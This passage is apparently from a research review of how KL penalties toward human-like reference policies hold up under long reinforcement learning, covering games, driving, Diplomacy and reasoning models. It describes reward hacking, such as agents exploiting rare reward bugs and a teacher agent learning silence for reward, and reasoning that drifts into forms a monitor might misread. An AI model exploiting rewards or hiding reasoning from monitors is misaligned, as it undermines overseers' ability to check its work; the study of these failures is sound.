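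Resetting the reference has a similar effect. Suppose the designers make the trained policy the new reference and train again with β still at 0.2. The odds of attacking are again multiplied by 148, and the agent attacks 96% of the time. After a third round, it attacks 99.97% of the time. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, every reset counts the same evidence again, so three rounds at β = 0.2 give the same policy as one round at a third of that β. Resets also undo the main advantage of KL(π_ref‖π). With that penalty, the human-like share falls from 20% after the first round to 3.4% after the second and 0.6% after the third, because each round protects only the human-like share that the previous round left.

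In Zhang and Ba's method, the reference's weights shift a small fraction of the way towards the agent's current weights after each update. If the reward keeps pushing in the same direction, the distance between the agent and its reference settles at a fixed value while both keep moving. Their equations imply that a penalty strong enough to stop the agent near a fixed reference might only halve the agent's speed when the reference follows it. With this method, a small reasoning model scored 53.9% on a set of olympiad problems, compared with 50.8% with GRPO. But a reference that follows the agent soon stops representing how people behave.

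β can also rise. Some systems adjust it during training to keep the divergence near a target. In the kitten example, attacking 13% of the time corresponds to a divergence of about 0.51. If the designers hold the divergence there, the attack rate stays at 13% however large the rewards become. This removes the dilution that comes from a growing task reward, but it also fixes in advance how much the agent may change.

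### Rewards with extreme values

For some rewards, a policy can exploit errors in the reward while diverging only slightly from the reference policy. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study rewards that are the sum of what designers want and an error. They prove that if the rewards earned by the reference policy are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential decline, some policies earn arbitrarily high average reward with almost no divergence. If the error makes the tail heavy, such a policy may be no more useful than the reference policy.

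Suppose the chance that the reference policy earns more than t is 1/t². It then earns over a million about once in 10¹² games. An agent that does so once in 10,000 games adds at least 100 to its average reward, but its divergence from the reference policy is only 0.0001·ln(10⁸), or about 0.002. If the chance were e^(−t) instead, the same change would give a divergence of about 100.

Such an agent would play like a person in 9,999 games out of 10,000 and exploit a bug in the remaining one. The penalty would have failed seriously as a safeguard, even though the agent's style stayed mostly human. Training might not end there, however. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both keep growing.

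They tested two open reward models for language and found mostly light tails. Even when they searched for text that one of the models overrated, using the best example 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of more than 13. In games, a rare trick can earn much more. Success on *Motif*'s Oracle task was worth 500. If a human-like reference used the hallucination trick once in a million games and otherwise earned nothing, β would have to be above 36, ignoring discounting, to keep the trick to less than half of games. A penalty that strong would far outweigh the language model's reward, which adds about 0.1 for a good new message.

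A light-tailed or bounded reward avoids the strict form of the problem. If designers can't change the reward, they can change the divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to actions that have become many times more likely. Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the ratio π/π_ref before taking the logarithm. For the agent with the one-in-10,000 exploit, the divergence is 9.2, compared with 0.002 under KL.

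Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that limiting this divergence limits the reward an agent can gain for a class of heavy tails somewhat lighter than the one in this example. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on a reward model, the higher-order penalties kept the trained reward closer to the intended one than the KL penalty did.

### A reference that allows what people would never do

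The reference policy is usually an imperfect model of people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this can matter. Suppose a person would never attack the kitten, but the reference gives attacking a probability of 0.1% because its data can't rule it out. This is an excellent prediction of human play, but an agent that attacks 0.1% of the time has no divergence from the reference, even though its divergence from the person is infinite.

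Their main theorem concerns an idealised reference that considers every computable explanation of the human data and gives more weight to simpler ones. When something unprecedented happens, this reference assigns some probability to people responding with a simple new behaviour. If a strategy that earns nearly the maximum reward is simple to describe, the agent can then switch to it with only a limited increase in divergence from the reference. The bound on this increase doesn't depend directly on the amount of human data. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events unprecedented, and this happens extremely slowly.

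To see whether a real model behaves similarly, Cohen and colleagues used the language model Mixtral as both the reference and a simulated student. The agent played the teacher and was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies. They first tried an ordinary fixed penalty, which was "swamped and ignored" once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, as the formula predicts. When they made the penalty large enough to prevent this, the agent didn't learn at all.

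They then gave the agent a divergence budget for the whole conversation and gradually raised it to 10 or 20 during training. A budget of 10 lets an agent always do something the reference does once in about 22,000 conversations. With a budget of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a budget of 10, the teacher was silent less consistently. When GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts, it chose the original model's over the budget-20 agent's 89% of the time and over the budget-10 agent's 85% of the time.

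The agent used most of its penalty budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost nothing to the penalty. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so the agent's behaviour was probably further from that of real teachers than from Mixtral's model of them. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theorem, because silence earned a high reward under this particular scoring rule, which doesn't show that high-reward strategies are simple in general. But it shows that a penalty can fail when the reference model tends to continue whatever pattern the agent has started.

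The proposed remedy is a more pessimistic reference, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the person assigns to it. If the true model is among them, anything the person would never do gets a probability of zero, and no finite budget allows it. The probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference for a large model.

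The penalty can also become too large. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes references that become too certain in situations the demonstrations didn't cover. If a reference predicts a steering angle with a bell curve, making the curve ten times narrower makes the penalty for the same deviation a hundred times larger. In the paper's experiments, very narrow references made the penalty explode and training unstable, even when the reference's average action was reasonably good.

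### Small departures that add up

An agent can stay close to human behaviour at each step and still end up with a strategy that no person would follow. A divergence of 0.01 per step is barely noticeable, but over 1,000 steps it adds up to 10, which is the smaller of the total budgets Cohen and colleagues used. When they lengthened the conversations without raising the total budget, the average divergence per word fell, but the silences were about as frequent as before with the smaller budget and more frequent with the larger one. They conclude that designers should watch the total divergence over an episode rather than the average per step.

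For language models that reason at length, Zhang and Ba instead recommend penalizing divergence at each word rather than over the whole sequence. A whole-sequence penalty counts the divergence of all later words against each word, while a per-word penalty counts only that word's own divergence. Their aim was higher accuracy, and they found that the per-word penalty works better when the reward is reliable. When the aim is to keep an agent human-like, penalizing each step separately has a weakness, because it gives the agent no reason to avoid situations in which the reward will later pull it away from the reference.

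Designers can base the penalty on how often the agent and the reference visit each situation, rather than on their actions. A NetHack agent that spends the whole game beside a yellow mold would then receive a large penalty even if each of its moves looked ordinary. Kwa and colleagues cite a proposal by Cassidy Laidlaw and others to do this, but point out that a KL penalty on visit frequencies is still vulnerable to heavy-tailed rewards.

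### Anchors that preserve human mistakes

The arithmetic in the kitten example, where the rare action was the one to prevent, also applies when the rare action is the right one. If people find the best move in some position only 0.1% of the time, an agent with β = 0.2 and a reward gap of 1 will repeat the human mistake 87% of the time under a reverse KL penalty and 20% under a forward KL penalty. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a penalty on the full policy, in either direction, always prevents the agent from reaching perfect accuracy if the reference makes mistakes.

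The proof divides the penalty into three parts: changes in how often the agent succeeds, in how it succeeds, and in how it fails. Keeping only the second part would let the agent stop making human mistakes while still encouraging it to succeed in a human way. Ideally, this would produce the reference policy with its failures removed, but *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* finds that a network may be unable to reach this target. The approach also needs a clear line between success and failure. In NetHack, where the score has no upper limit, sparing the kitten could count as a small failure.

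Other recent training methods try to keep several strategies available without relying on an anchor. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, five common ways of training language models to reason, including two with a divergence penalty, all ended in a sudden loss of accuracy. Their alternative has another language model suggest several strategies for each problem, trains the agent on all of them, and stops any one strategy from growing much faster than the rest. Accuracy stayed stable and was up to 13.4 percentage points higher than with the older training methods. A human-like strategy could survive this way if it were among the suggestions, though the agent wouldn't necessarily use it as often as people do.

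*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead changes the reward, dividing the reward for each outcome by the probability that the agent produces it. The agent then produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. If sparing the kitten earns 10 and attacking it earns 11, the agent spares it 48% of the time, and doubling both rewards doesn't change that share. This removes the exponential loss, but it also removes the influence of the human-like reference policy. The agent attacks the kitten in more than half of games even if the reference policy spares it 99.9% of the time. Restoring the human habit requires adding a KL penalty again, and designers then have to set its β relative to the size of the reward.

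## Human-anchored agents in games and driving

Almost all agents trained to stay close to a human-like reference policy use one based on recorded human actions, not on a language model. They are still the best evidence on whether a penalty can keep behaviour human-like under heavy training, because some have trained for much longer than *Motif*'s agents and their designers often compared them with records of real human behaviour.

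### Twenty billion steps of driving

Cornelisse and colleagues trained their cars for 20 billion steps, which is about 63 years of driving and ten times as many steps as *Motif*'s agents took. The cars learned by self-play, meaning that copies of the same policy drove every vehicle on the road. The reward was only +1 for arriving and −1 for crashing or leaving the road. The researchers call their method "spiced self-play" because the anchor needs so little human data, with half an hour being enough for the main result.

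In the main test, one car drove among replays of recorded human traffic. A collision counted as the car's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the car was moving towards it.

| Measure, among replayed human traffic | No anchor | Human anchor |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Realism score | 0.680 | 0.725 |
| Average trip length, in steps | 38 | 64 |
| Average distance ahead of or behind the human driver | 13.3 m | 5.6 m |
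| Average sideways distance from the human path | 2.4 m | 1.3 m |

The realism score compares features such as speed, acceleration and distance to other vehicles with those in the recordings. The anchored cars also had less violent collisions. Of their at-fault collisions, 2.0% changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23.3% for cars without an anchor.

Trip length is the most useful of these figures for judging dilution, because the task reward favours driving faster than humans do. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, arriving after 38 steps is worth 0.68 and arriving after 64 steps is worth 0.53. The slower pace therefore reduces an agent's discounted reward by nearly a quarter, yet the anchored cars still drove that way after 20 billion steps. Despite the difference in pace, both kinds of car completed about 97% of trips without a collision or leaving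 the road.

Cornelisse and colleagues also tracked the divergence from the anchor during training. It rose throughout without the penalty but stayed low with it, even though cars trained either way became about equally good at reaching their destinations. The low divergence is what the theory predicts for a fixed anchor and a fixed coefficient, and it is the clearest sign so far that long training alone doesn't have to erode human-like behaviour.

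The driving task itself makes human-like behaviour easier to preserve. A perfect trip earns a reward of 1 whatever the driver's skill, so the reward for driving in an inhuman way can't keep growing as the agent improves. NetHack's score has no such ceiling, so the same coefficient might protect human-like behaviour much less there.

### Bad anchors and drivers who can't react

The anchor policy, which was fitted to 30 minutes of data, drives poorly on its own and completed only 37% of the replay trips without colliding or leaving the road. Training evidently removed most of its mistakes while keeping much of its style, and Cornelisse and colleagues say they don't fully understand how.

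The size of the KL coefficient may explain part of it. With the direction of KL penalty used here, a habit starts to weaken when it lowers reward by more than the coefficient, which was 0.075. A crash lowers reward by at least 1, while arriving one step later lowers it by less than 0.01. On these figures, the penalty is too weak to preserve crashes but strong enough to preserve a relaxed pace. The comparison is rough because PPO programs often rescale rewards internally.

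The anchored cars still made some mistakes, as their higher off-road rate shows. The amount of human data also mattered when there was very little of it. With an anchor fitted to 10 minutes of driving, at-fault collisions fell to 1.4%, but collisions of all kinds rose from 2.7% to 3.9%. Using more than 30 minutes made little difference to at-fault collisions and didn't improve the realism score. *SMART*, a model that learned by imitation from 52 days of driving, scored higher on realism (0.755) but caused more collisions (1.6%) than the anchored cars.

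A larger doubt is that the replayed drivers follow their recorded paths whatever the agent does. On 200 difficult scenes with many crossing paths, cars trained without an anchor caused collisions in 4.9% of replays, while those with anchors from at least 30 minutes of data did so in 2.1% to 2.8%. The advantage shrank when the researchers let the other vehicles react, using a simple rule for keeping a safe distance. The unanchored cars then caused collisions in 3.8% of runs and the anchored ones in 2.2% to 3.6%. With standard errors of about 0.4 percentage points, the smallest of these differences could be noise.

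Replay may exaggerate the benefit of an anchor, because it penalizes any departure from what the original driver did at that moment, even when a real driver nearby might brake or move over. But the rule-based cars aren't human either, so they have no human expectations for the agent to violate. Only tests with people could settle how much the anchor helps.

### How strong the pull has to be

Cornelisse and colleagues used the same coefficient and training length for every anchored run, so their results don't show when driving would stop being human-like. Their network takes the coefficient as an input, so they could have trained one agent across many values, but they kept it fixed. One run takes 15 hours on a single graphics card, so testing ten coefficients separately would take less than a week.

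An earlier paper, *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, did vary the coefficient, testing nine values between 0.001 and 0.2 and choosing 0.06. At that value, a measure of distance from the human paths fell from 1.32 to 0.54, while the share of cars reaching their goals fell by about one percentage point. Stronger penalties made the cars leave the road more often, because the cars copied more of the anchor's errors. The paper's training runs were much shorter and ended while the cars were still improving. In those runs too, divergence from the anchor kept rising without the penalty and stayed small with it.

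Jacob and colleagues ran the most informative sweep for games, adding search to policies that imitate human chess and Go players. The search looks at possible continuations and spends more effort on promising moves. A setting called c controls how strongly it favours moves to which the imitation policy assigns high probability. The table gives the percentage of human moves that the program predicted correctly as c was reduced.

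| Players predicted | Human policy alone | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100–1199 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated 1900–1999 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

A little optimization made the programs more human-like. People also try to win, and a policy that only imitates their moves misses some of their planning. Stronger chess players plan further ahead, which is probably why a weaker pull towards the imitation policy predicts their moves best. Many settings improved both prediction and strength, and some of the resulting programs won more than 90% of games against the imitation policy alone. When the pull was too weak, however, the program became less human-like than the imitation policy it started from.

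More search can have the same effect as a lower c. To decide which move to explore next, the program adds a bonus to each move's estimated value:

c·τ·√N/(n + 1)

Here τ is the move's probability under the human policy, N is the number of continuations tried so far, and n is the number that began with this move. If each move keeps its share of the search, n grows in step with N and the bonus shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so four times as much search halves the pull towards human moves. Jacob and colleagues used 50 continuations per move. The formula implies that with 800, a c of 2 would pull about as weakly as a c of 0.5 did in their test, though they did not measure this. A stronger optimizer can therefore change the target as well as get closer to it, unless the designers raise c to compensate.

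### Partners who expect human play

A chess agent doesn't need to play like a human to play well. Chess is a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and in a balanced game of this kind a perfect strategy doesn't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Self-play can in principle find such a strategy without any human data. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* why this stops working when players need to cooperate. There may be countless conventions for cooperating, of which people use only a few, and copies of an agent playing each other can settle on one that people don't use.

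Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory but need each other's help. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they must infer each other's intentions from their moves. DORA, an agent trained entirely by self-play, was superhuman at a two-player version but played badly in the full game with six human-like players.

Starting from a human policy didn't stop training from moving an agent far from human play. Jacob and colleagues found that an agent trained in a similar way to DORA, but from a human starting policy, predicted 37.8% of human orders, compared with 29.1% for DORA. When they instead applied a KL penalty during search, search with a coefficient of 0.1 predicted people as accurately as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of that policy. With a coefficient of 0.001, search predicted people somewhat less accurately,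 but it still beat search without any penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in prediction. They also report much better play in the cooperative card game Hanabi, with similar or better prediction of people.

Bakhtin and colleagues then kept the human anchor during self-play training. Their agent, Diplodocus, assumes that the other players stay close to human play to varying degrees. It chooses its own moves with a weaker anchor, so that it can exploit what it expects them to do. In a 200-game tournament, each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games. They therefore succeeded by predicting people well and departing from human habits when that helped, rather than by being as human as possible.

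Whether human-likeness helps or hurts can depend on the other agents. In the 2024 driving project, when cars drove among copies of themselves on new scenes, anchored cars reached their goals 87% of the time and unanchored cars 86%. When one car drove among replayed human traffic, the unanchored car collided on 27.3% of trips and the anchored one on 14.7%. Two copies can pass very close to each other because each can predict how the other drives, but a human driver doesn't expect such a close pass or leave room for it.

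In another comparison, which used ten repeated runs on fewer scenes, anchored cars did slightly worse than unanchored cars when each drove among copies of itself. Anchored cars reached their goals 91.1% of the time, compared with 93.6% for unanchored cars, and collided more often (5.0% against 3.3%). Testing the agents only in self-play would therefore make the human habits look slightly harmful.

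During self-play, the task reward also gives cars no incentive to be predictable to people, because there are no people on the road. Adding replayed human drivers to training changes this. Cars trained among them without an anchor collided on 19.5% of trips, compared with 27.3% for cars trained only with copies of themselves. When human partners affect the task reward, some human-like behaviour helps with the task, so giving that reward more weight should strengthen the behaviour. But an agent may learn to fit in only with those particular partners. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained cars against replayed traffic, the cars' collision rate was 0.2% to 0.3% in that traffic but 0.8% to 1.2% among copies of themselves.

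### Penalties that preserve skills

Some well-known agents have used a human anchor mainly to help them learn. AlphaStar, which reached expert level in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, started from a policy that imitated people and was trained with a KL penalty for diverging from it. The stated purpose, as quoted by Jacob and colleagues, was to "aid in exploration and to preserve strategic diversity". AlphaStar's success is good evidence that an anchor can be compatible with strong play, but it doesn't measure how human that play was.

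In Minecraft, an anchor seems to preserve skills that have not yet been rewarded. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes an agent that learned from about 70,000 hours of online gameplay videos and was then trained with rewards for collecting a sequence of items on the way to a diamond pickaxe. Without a KL penalty, the agent got only as far as logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. It probably forgot how to make later items, such as a wooden pickaxe, while it was practising the first ones. The task required those later skills, but training did not preserve them because they had not yet led to any reward.

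The anchor also has to contain the right behaviour. Dharna and colleagues report that agents starting from the general video model failed to craft the items they needed. Agents starting from a version trained on the first few minutes of human games didn't have this problem, since players nearly always make a crafting table and simple tools at that stage.

Even so, *GROOT* (2023) compared several Minecraft agents and found that the version of VPT trained to mine diamonds had lost most of the human abilities it didn't need for that task. Wherever the researchers placed it, it began by looking for trees. A penalty during training can apparently help an agent complete a difficult task without preserving a broad range of human behaviour.

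Some designers deliberately phase out the anchor. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) trained VPT on smaller Minecraft goals with an anchor coefficient that started at 0.1 and shrank by 0.1% at each iteration, halving about every 700 iterations. This was meant to prevent forgetting early on and later let the agent reach the best policy for the task. Its experiments confirmed that the penalty mattered, even though training changed only small added modules and left most of the original network frozen.

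Recent robot models seem to need less protection. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained large pretrained models on one robot task after another by reinforcement learning and found little forgetting of earlier tasks. This required both a large pretrained model and a method that trains only a small set of added weights. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports less forgetting with a small set of added weights. But forgetting here means failing at old tasks, and a robot could keep every skill while no longer moving like the people who demonstrated them.

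### When a language model supplies the anchor

Two projects come closer to agents with language-model rewards, because a language model defines the reference policy. The more recent, *MAESTRO* (Wu, 2025), which is unrelated to *MaestroMotif*, also uses a language-model shaping reward. GPT-4o-mini set the parameters of the reference policy and the shaping reward for traffic lights at 16 intersections in Hangzhou. The penalty for departing from the reference was the squared difference between its outputs and the agent's, not a KL divergence. The penalty's coefficient fell steadily from 0.5 to zero over 200 episodes.

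Training ended just as the penalty reached zero, so the experiment can't show what would have happened afterwards. With the shaping reward and the reference policy, the average return rose only from 157.0 to 158.9, but it varied much less between the four runs. Wu added both at once, so it is unclear which helped. Wu also reports no measure of how close the final policy stayed to the language model's suggestions, and there is no obvious standard for human-like control of 16 intersections at once.

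Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, come closest to testing whether a language model's influence can outlast a weakening penalty. They began with a game for two players, Alice and Bob. Only Alice can see which of five balls earn a point and which lose one. She says a number, and Bob either picks a ball or ends the game. The obvious strategy is for Bob to pick the ball Alice names and stop when she repeats a number, but many other codes work just as well. Ordinary training produced arbitrary codes. When training used a reference policy from a language model that had been told to pick the number Alice said, the players found the obvious strategy in all ten runs.

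The next test used Hanabi, in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They can give hints about a card's colour or rank, and together they try to play as many of 25 cards as possible in the right order. Experienced players often agree that a colour hint means "play this card" and a rank hint means "keep it", though the reverse works equally well. Hu and Sadigh wrote an instruction for each convention, asked GPT-3.5 whether each possible action fitted it given the partner's last move, and used the answers as the reference policy.

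They weakened the penalty during training in two ways. For agents trained by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, the penalty's coefficient started at 0.15 and halved every 50,000 batches of games, reaching about 0.009 for the last fifth of the 250,000 batches. For agents trained with PPO, it fell from 0.05 to 0.01 over 250,000 batches and stayed there for another 500,000, so these agents spent two thirds of their training with the penalty at a fifth of its original strength.

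At the end of training, both kinds of agent still relied heavily on the type of hint in their instruction, and they scored about as well as agents without an instruction. The Q-learning agents averaged 23.78 and 23.92 points under the two instructions, compared with 23.96 without one. The PPO agents averaged 24.25 and 24.10, compared with 24.25.

The game itself probably helped keep the convention in place. An uninstructed Q-learning agent scored only about 21 to 22 points when paired with an instructed one, while two agents trained separately under the same instruction scored about 23.8. The task reward favoured neither convention at the start, but once both players read a colour hint as "play this card", a player who switched to rank hints would lose points. Nothing similar keeps the NetHack agent from harming the kitten, because no other player relies on the agent to spare it.

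The experiment never lowered the coefficient to zero, so the end of the process is untested, and Hu and Sadigh don't report how the agents' hints changed as the coefficient fell. With the main instructions, the language model's answers were identical to those of a simple hand-written rule, so the human convention came from the people who wrote the instructions. Randomly reversing 10% to 15% of the answers had no noticeable effect on how well the resulting agents played with the original agents.

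Finally, ten people each played one game with an uninstructed agent and one with each of two instructed agents. Before playing with one of the instructed agents, they read the instruction it had trained on. With that agent, they averaged 18.7 points and lost one of the ten games. With the other instructed agent, whose convention they hadn't read, they averaged 7.8 points and lost six games, no better than the 9.8 points and five losses with the uninstructed agent. People use both conventions, but this helped little when players didn't know which one their partner was following.

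## What long reinforcement learning does to human-like reasoning in language models

Hu and Sadigh weakened their penalty without removing it, so their Hanabi experiments don't show what happens to a human convention when nothing in training supports it. The usual training of reasoning models comes close to testing this. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, or chain of thought, before it answers. It first learns to predict text, much of it written by people. It then goes through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, typically earning a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward doesn't depend on whether a person could follow the working.

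These models are only indirect evidence about agents like *Motif*'s. Their human prior is the policy they start from, and no separate reward encourages them to stay close to it, so they resemble an agent whose designers removed the shaping reward and kept training it. They are still worth studying because their training is so extensive. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 671-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, wrote more than 5 million practice answers, many of them thousands of words long.

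### Three ways to write a solution

Most developers don't publish their pretraining data, which makes it hard to tell whether a model's habit came from pretraining or from reinforcement learning. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million or 1 billion parameters, on mathematical text and worked solutions in three recognisable formats. TinyGSM solutions are short programs. OpenMathInstruct1 solutions also use code, but with different markers, and OpenMathInstruct2 solutions are ordinary prose. The researchers then rewarded the models for correct answers to school mathematics problems.

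A small model that had seen all three formats switched almost entirely to TinyGSM within its first pass over the problems. Its accuracy rose fastest during the same period, so the change of format accompanied much of the early improvement.

Neither a format's initial share of answers nor its initial accuracy reliably predicted whether a model would end up using it. One small model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in TinyGSM, and ended up using TinyGSM. With twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the starting shares were similar and TinyGSM was still more accurate, but the model settled on OpenMathInstruct1 and its accuracy fell. The larger model trained on all three formats moved to prose, which had been its rarest format, even though TinyGSM had been its most accurate.

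Geodesic's toy model can't produce that last result, because each of its actions has a fixed reward. In a real model, accuracy within a format can improve during training, so a format with more room to improve could overtake the others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model was better at answering correctly in prose. If so, greater capability favoured the more readable format without any reward for readability. However, the comparison covers only two sizes of model. Other language models also wrote the solutions in all three formats, so the comparison concerns habits learned in pretraining more than human ones.

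Quotation style is closer to a truly neutral trait. Python programmers can put either single or double quotation marks around the comment that describes a program, and the result is the same. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM used both at first but settled on one during reinforcement learning. The toy model predicts this kind of narrowing, but the style might also have spread because it happened to accompany correct answers.

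With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.001, the small model almost entirely stopped writing solutions in prose. With 0.01, it still wrote some and was about as accurate on a single attempt. Its chance of getting at least one of 64 attempts right held steady with the stronger penalty but declined slightly with the weaker one. Removing the penalty gave similar performance to the weaker setting.

Both coefficients are small compared with a reward of 1. If one format gives the right answer 10 percentage points more often than another, the best policy under a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 multiplies the odds of using the better format by e^100. With a coefficient of 0.01, it multiplies them by e^10, or about 22,000. Neither coefficient is large enough to keep the weaker format in use for long. The surviving prose solutions probably either were for questions where both formats worked about equally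 well or hadn't had time to disappear.

Zhao and colleagues also tried expert iteration, which samples 64 answers to each problem, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes the original model on them. This produced only a mild shift towards one format. They think this is because every round starts again from the original model, which keeps the fine-tuned model close to it. Expert iteration also improved accuracy less than PPO did.

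### From human games to chess puzzles

Chess makes it easier to see whether reinforcement learning can go beyond choosing between common formats and bring out behaviour that pretraining left almost absent, because researchers can list every legal move and its probability. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* pretrained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on fast games that people had played on Lichess in 2022, about 54 billion tokens at four tokens per move. Supervised fine-tuning then taught the models to reason in chess notation instead of English, writing out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, the models trained by reinforcement learning on about 62,000 puzzles, most of them easy.

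The researchers compared the fine-tuned policy with the policy after reinforcement learning on test puzzles at five levels of difficulty. On the easiest puzzles, reinforcement learning usually amplified a correct move that was already among the model's three most likely moves. On harder puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three. It also more often amplified a wrong move that was already likely, while the correct move stayed outside the top three.

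In one hard puzzle, the model trained on human games assigned about 95% probability to a single wrong move. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves, but the correct one was still unlikely. Over 750 steps of reinforcement learning, the correct move became the most likely, although another wrong move kept a substantial share of the probability.

If reinforcement learning only amplified existing preferences, raising every old probability to the same power and rescaling would reproduce the new policy. A power of 2, for example, turns probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% into 78%, 20% and 2%. For a model with 50 million parameters, the best-fitting power rose from 1.05 after 50 steps to 1.35 after 750, so training sharpened its preferences on average. But a single power accounted for only 17% of the change in the policy. Even with a separate power for each position, the median share accounted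 for was 49%.

Both accounts are partly right, because reinforcement learning amplifies existing behaviour where the starting policy is nearly good enough and replaces it where the starting policy fails. Human-like habits would then be most likely to survive on tasks that people already do well. For larger models, training hardly raised the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in sixteen attempts, and sometimes lowered it. Training also strengthened wrong moves that the models already favoured, which probably cancelled out much of the gain from finding new moves.

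However, the starting point for this comparison had already moved away from human play. Regressing the fine-tuned model's log-probabilities on those of the model trained on human games explained 40% of their variation. Regressing the log-probabilities after 750 steps of reinforcement learning on those of the fine-tuned model explained 56%. By this measure, supervised fine-tuning on puzzle solutions changed the model's probabilities more than the reinforcement learning that followed. Reinforcement learning amplified the moves that the fine-tuned model already considered most likely, which might not be the moves people favour.

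A model that agrees with a puzzle's solution doesn't necessarily agree with human players either. The researchers tested their pretrained models on human games held out of training. Repeating that test on the final models would directly measure how much human play had survived. The final models might predict human moves better or worse than the pretrained ones, since Jacob and colleagues found that a little optimization improved such predictions.

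The form of the reasoning changed too. Fine-tuning had taught the models to write continuations in a strict order, following one line to its end before returning to the last branching point. The reward did not depend on this order, and during reinforcement learning the models followed it less closely and went back to earlier lines more often, while the moves they considered improved. The 50-million-parameter model's moves also became much less varied. Their entropy, a measure of variety, fell from 1.37 to 0.71, while the entropy of the tokens in its reasoning fell only from 0.54 to 0.49.

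### Mixed languages and odd words

When a model reasons in ordinary language, this kind of drift can make the reasoning harder for people to read. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained directly from a pretrained model, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. DeepSeek rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between set markers. Its single-attempt accuracy on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but DeepSeek reported that its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, such as English and Chinese, within one answer.

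For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company began with supervised training on readable examples. It also added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. This reduced language mixing but slightly lowered performance, which DeepSeek accepted to make the reasoning more readable.

DeepSeek added the language reward to the reward for accuracy. Going from 70% to 100% of words in the target language therefore raised the total reward by 0.3, as much as raising the chance of a correct answer by 30 percentage points. With a perfect optimizer, that much language mixing would survive only if it improved accuracy by more than 30 points. The small loss in performance suggests that keeping to one language makes the model slightly worse at the task, which would explain why the habit faded under the task reward and why restoring it did little harm. But an extra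 reward can slow learning even when the two goals don't conflict, so the drop doesn't prove that mixing languages helped the model think.

Mixing languages isn't clearly inhuman either, since bilingual people do it all the time. Stranger cases occur within a single language. In September 2025, OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published excerpts from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, in which words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "vantage" kept turning up where their normal meanings made little sense. A reward for using English wouldn't have discouraged this, because the words are all English.

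The excerpts don't show why o3 wrote this way. The words may be filler that spread because it appeared in successful answers, like the traits that Soubki and colleagues studied, or they may have acquired some use that readers can't see. A monitor can ignore filler with little loss, but if the model is using the words to work something out, a monitor that ignores them could miss an important step.

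### Dropping the anchor or moving it

A fixed KL penalty should discourage odd words, since the pretrained model would rarely choose them. But developers of reasoning models have often removed the penalty or updated the reference policy as the model trained.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a KL penalty for drifting from a reference model. The penalty's coefficient was 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps of the 10,400-step run. Any language mixing that had appeared before a reset became part of the new reference, so the model could keep it without penalty.

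A team led by ByteDance dropped the penalty in a recipe called DAPO, published in March 2025. They argued that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning, so it makes little sense to penalise it for doing so. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 50% on the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 47% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained for twice as many steps. The team monitored the length and entropy of the answers during training, but neither measure shows whether a person could read the answers.

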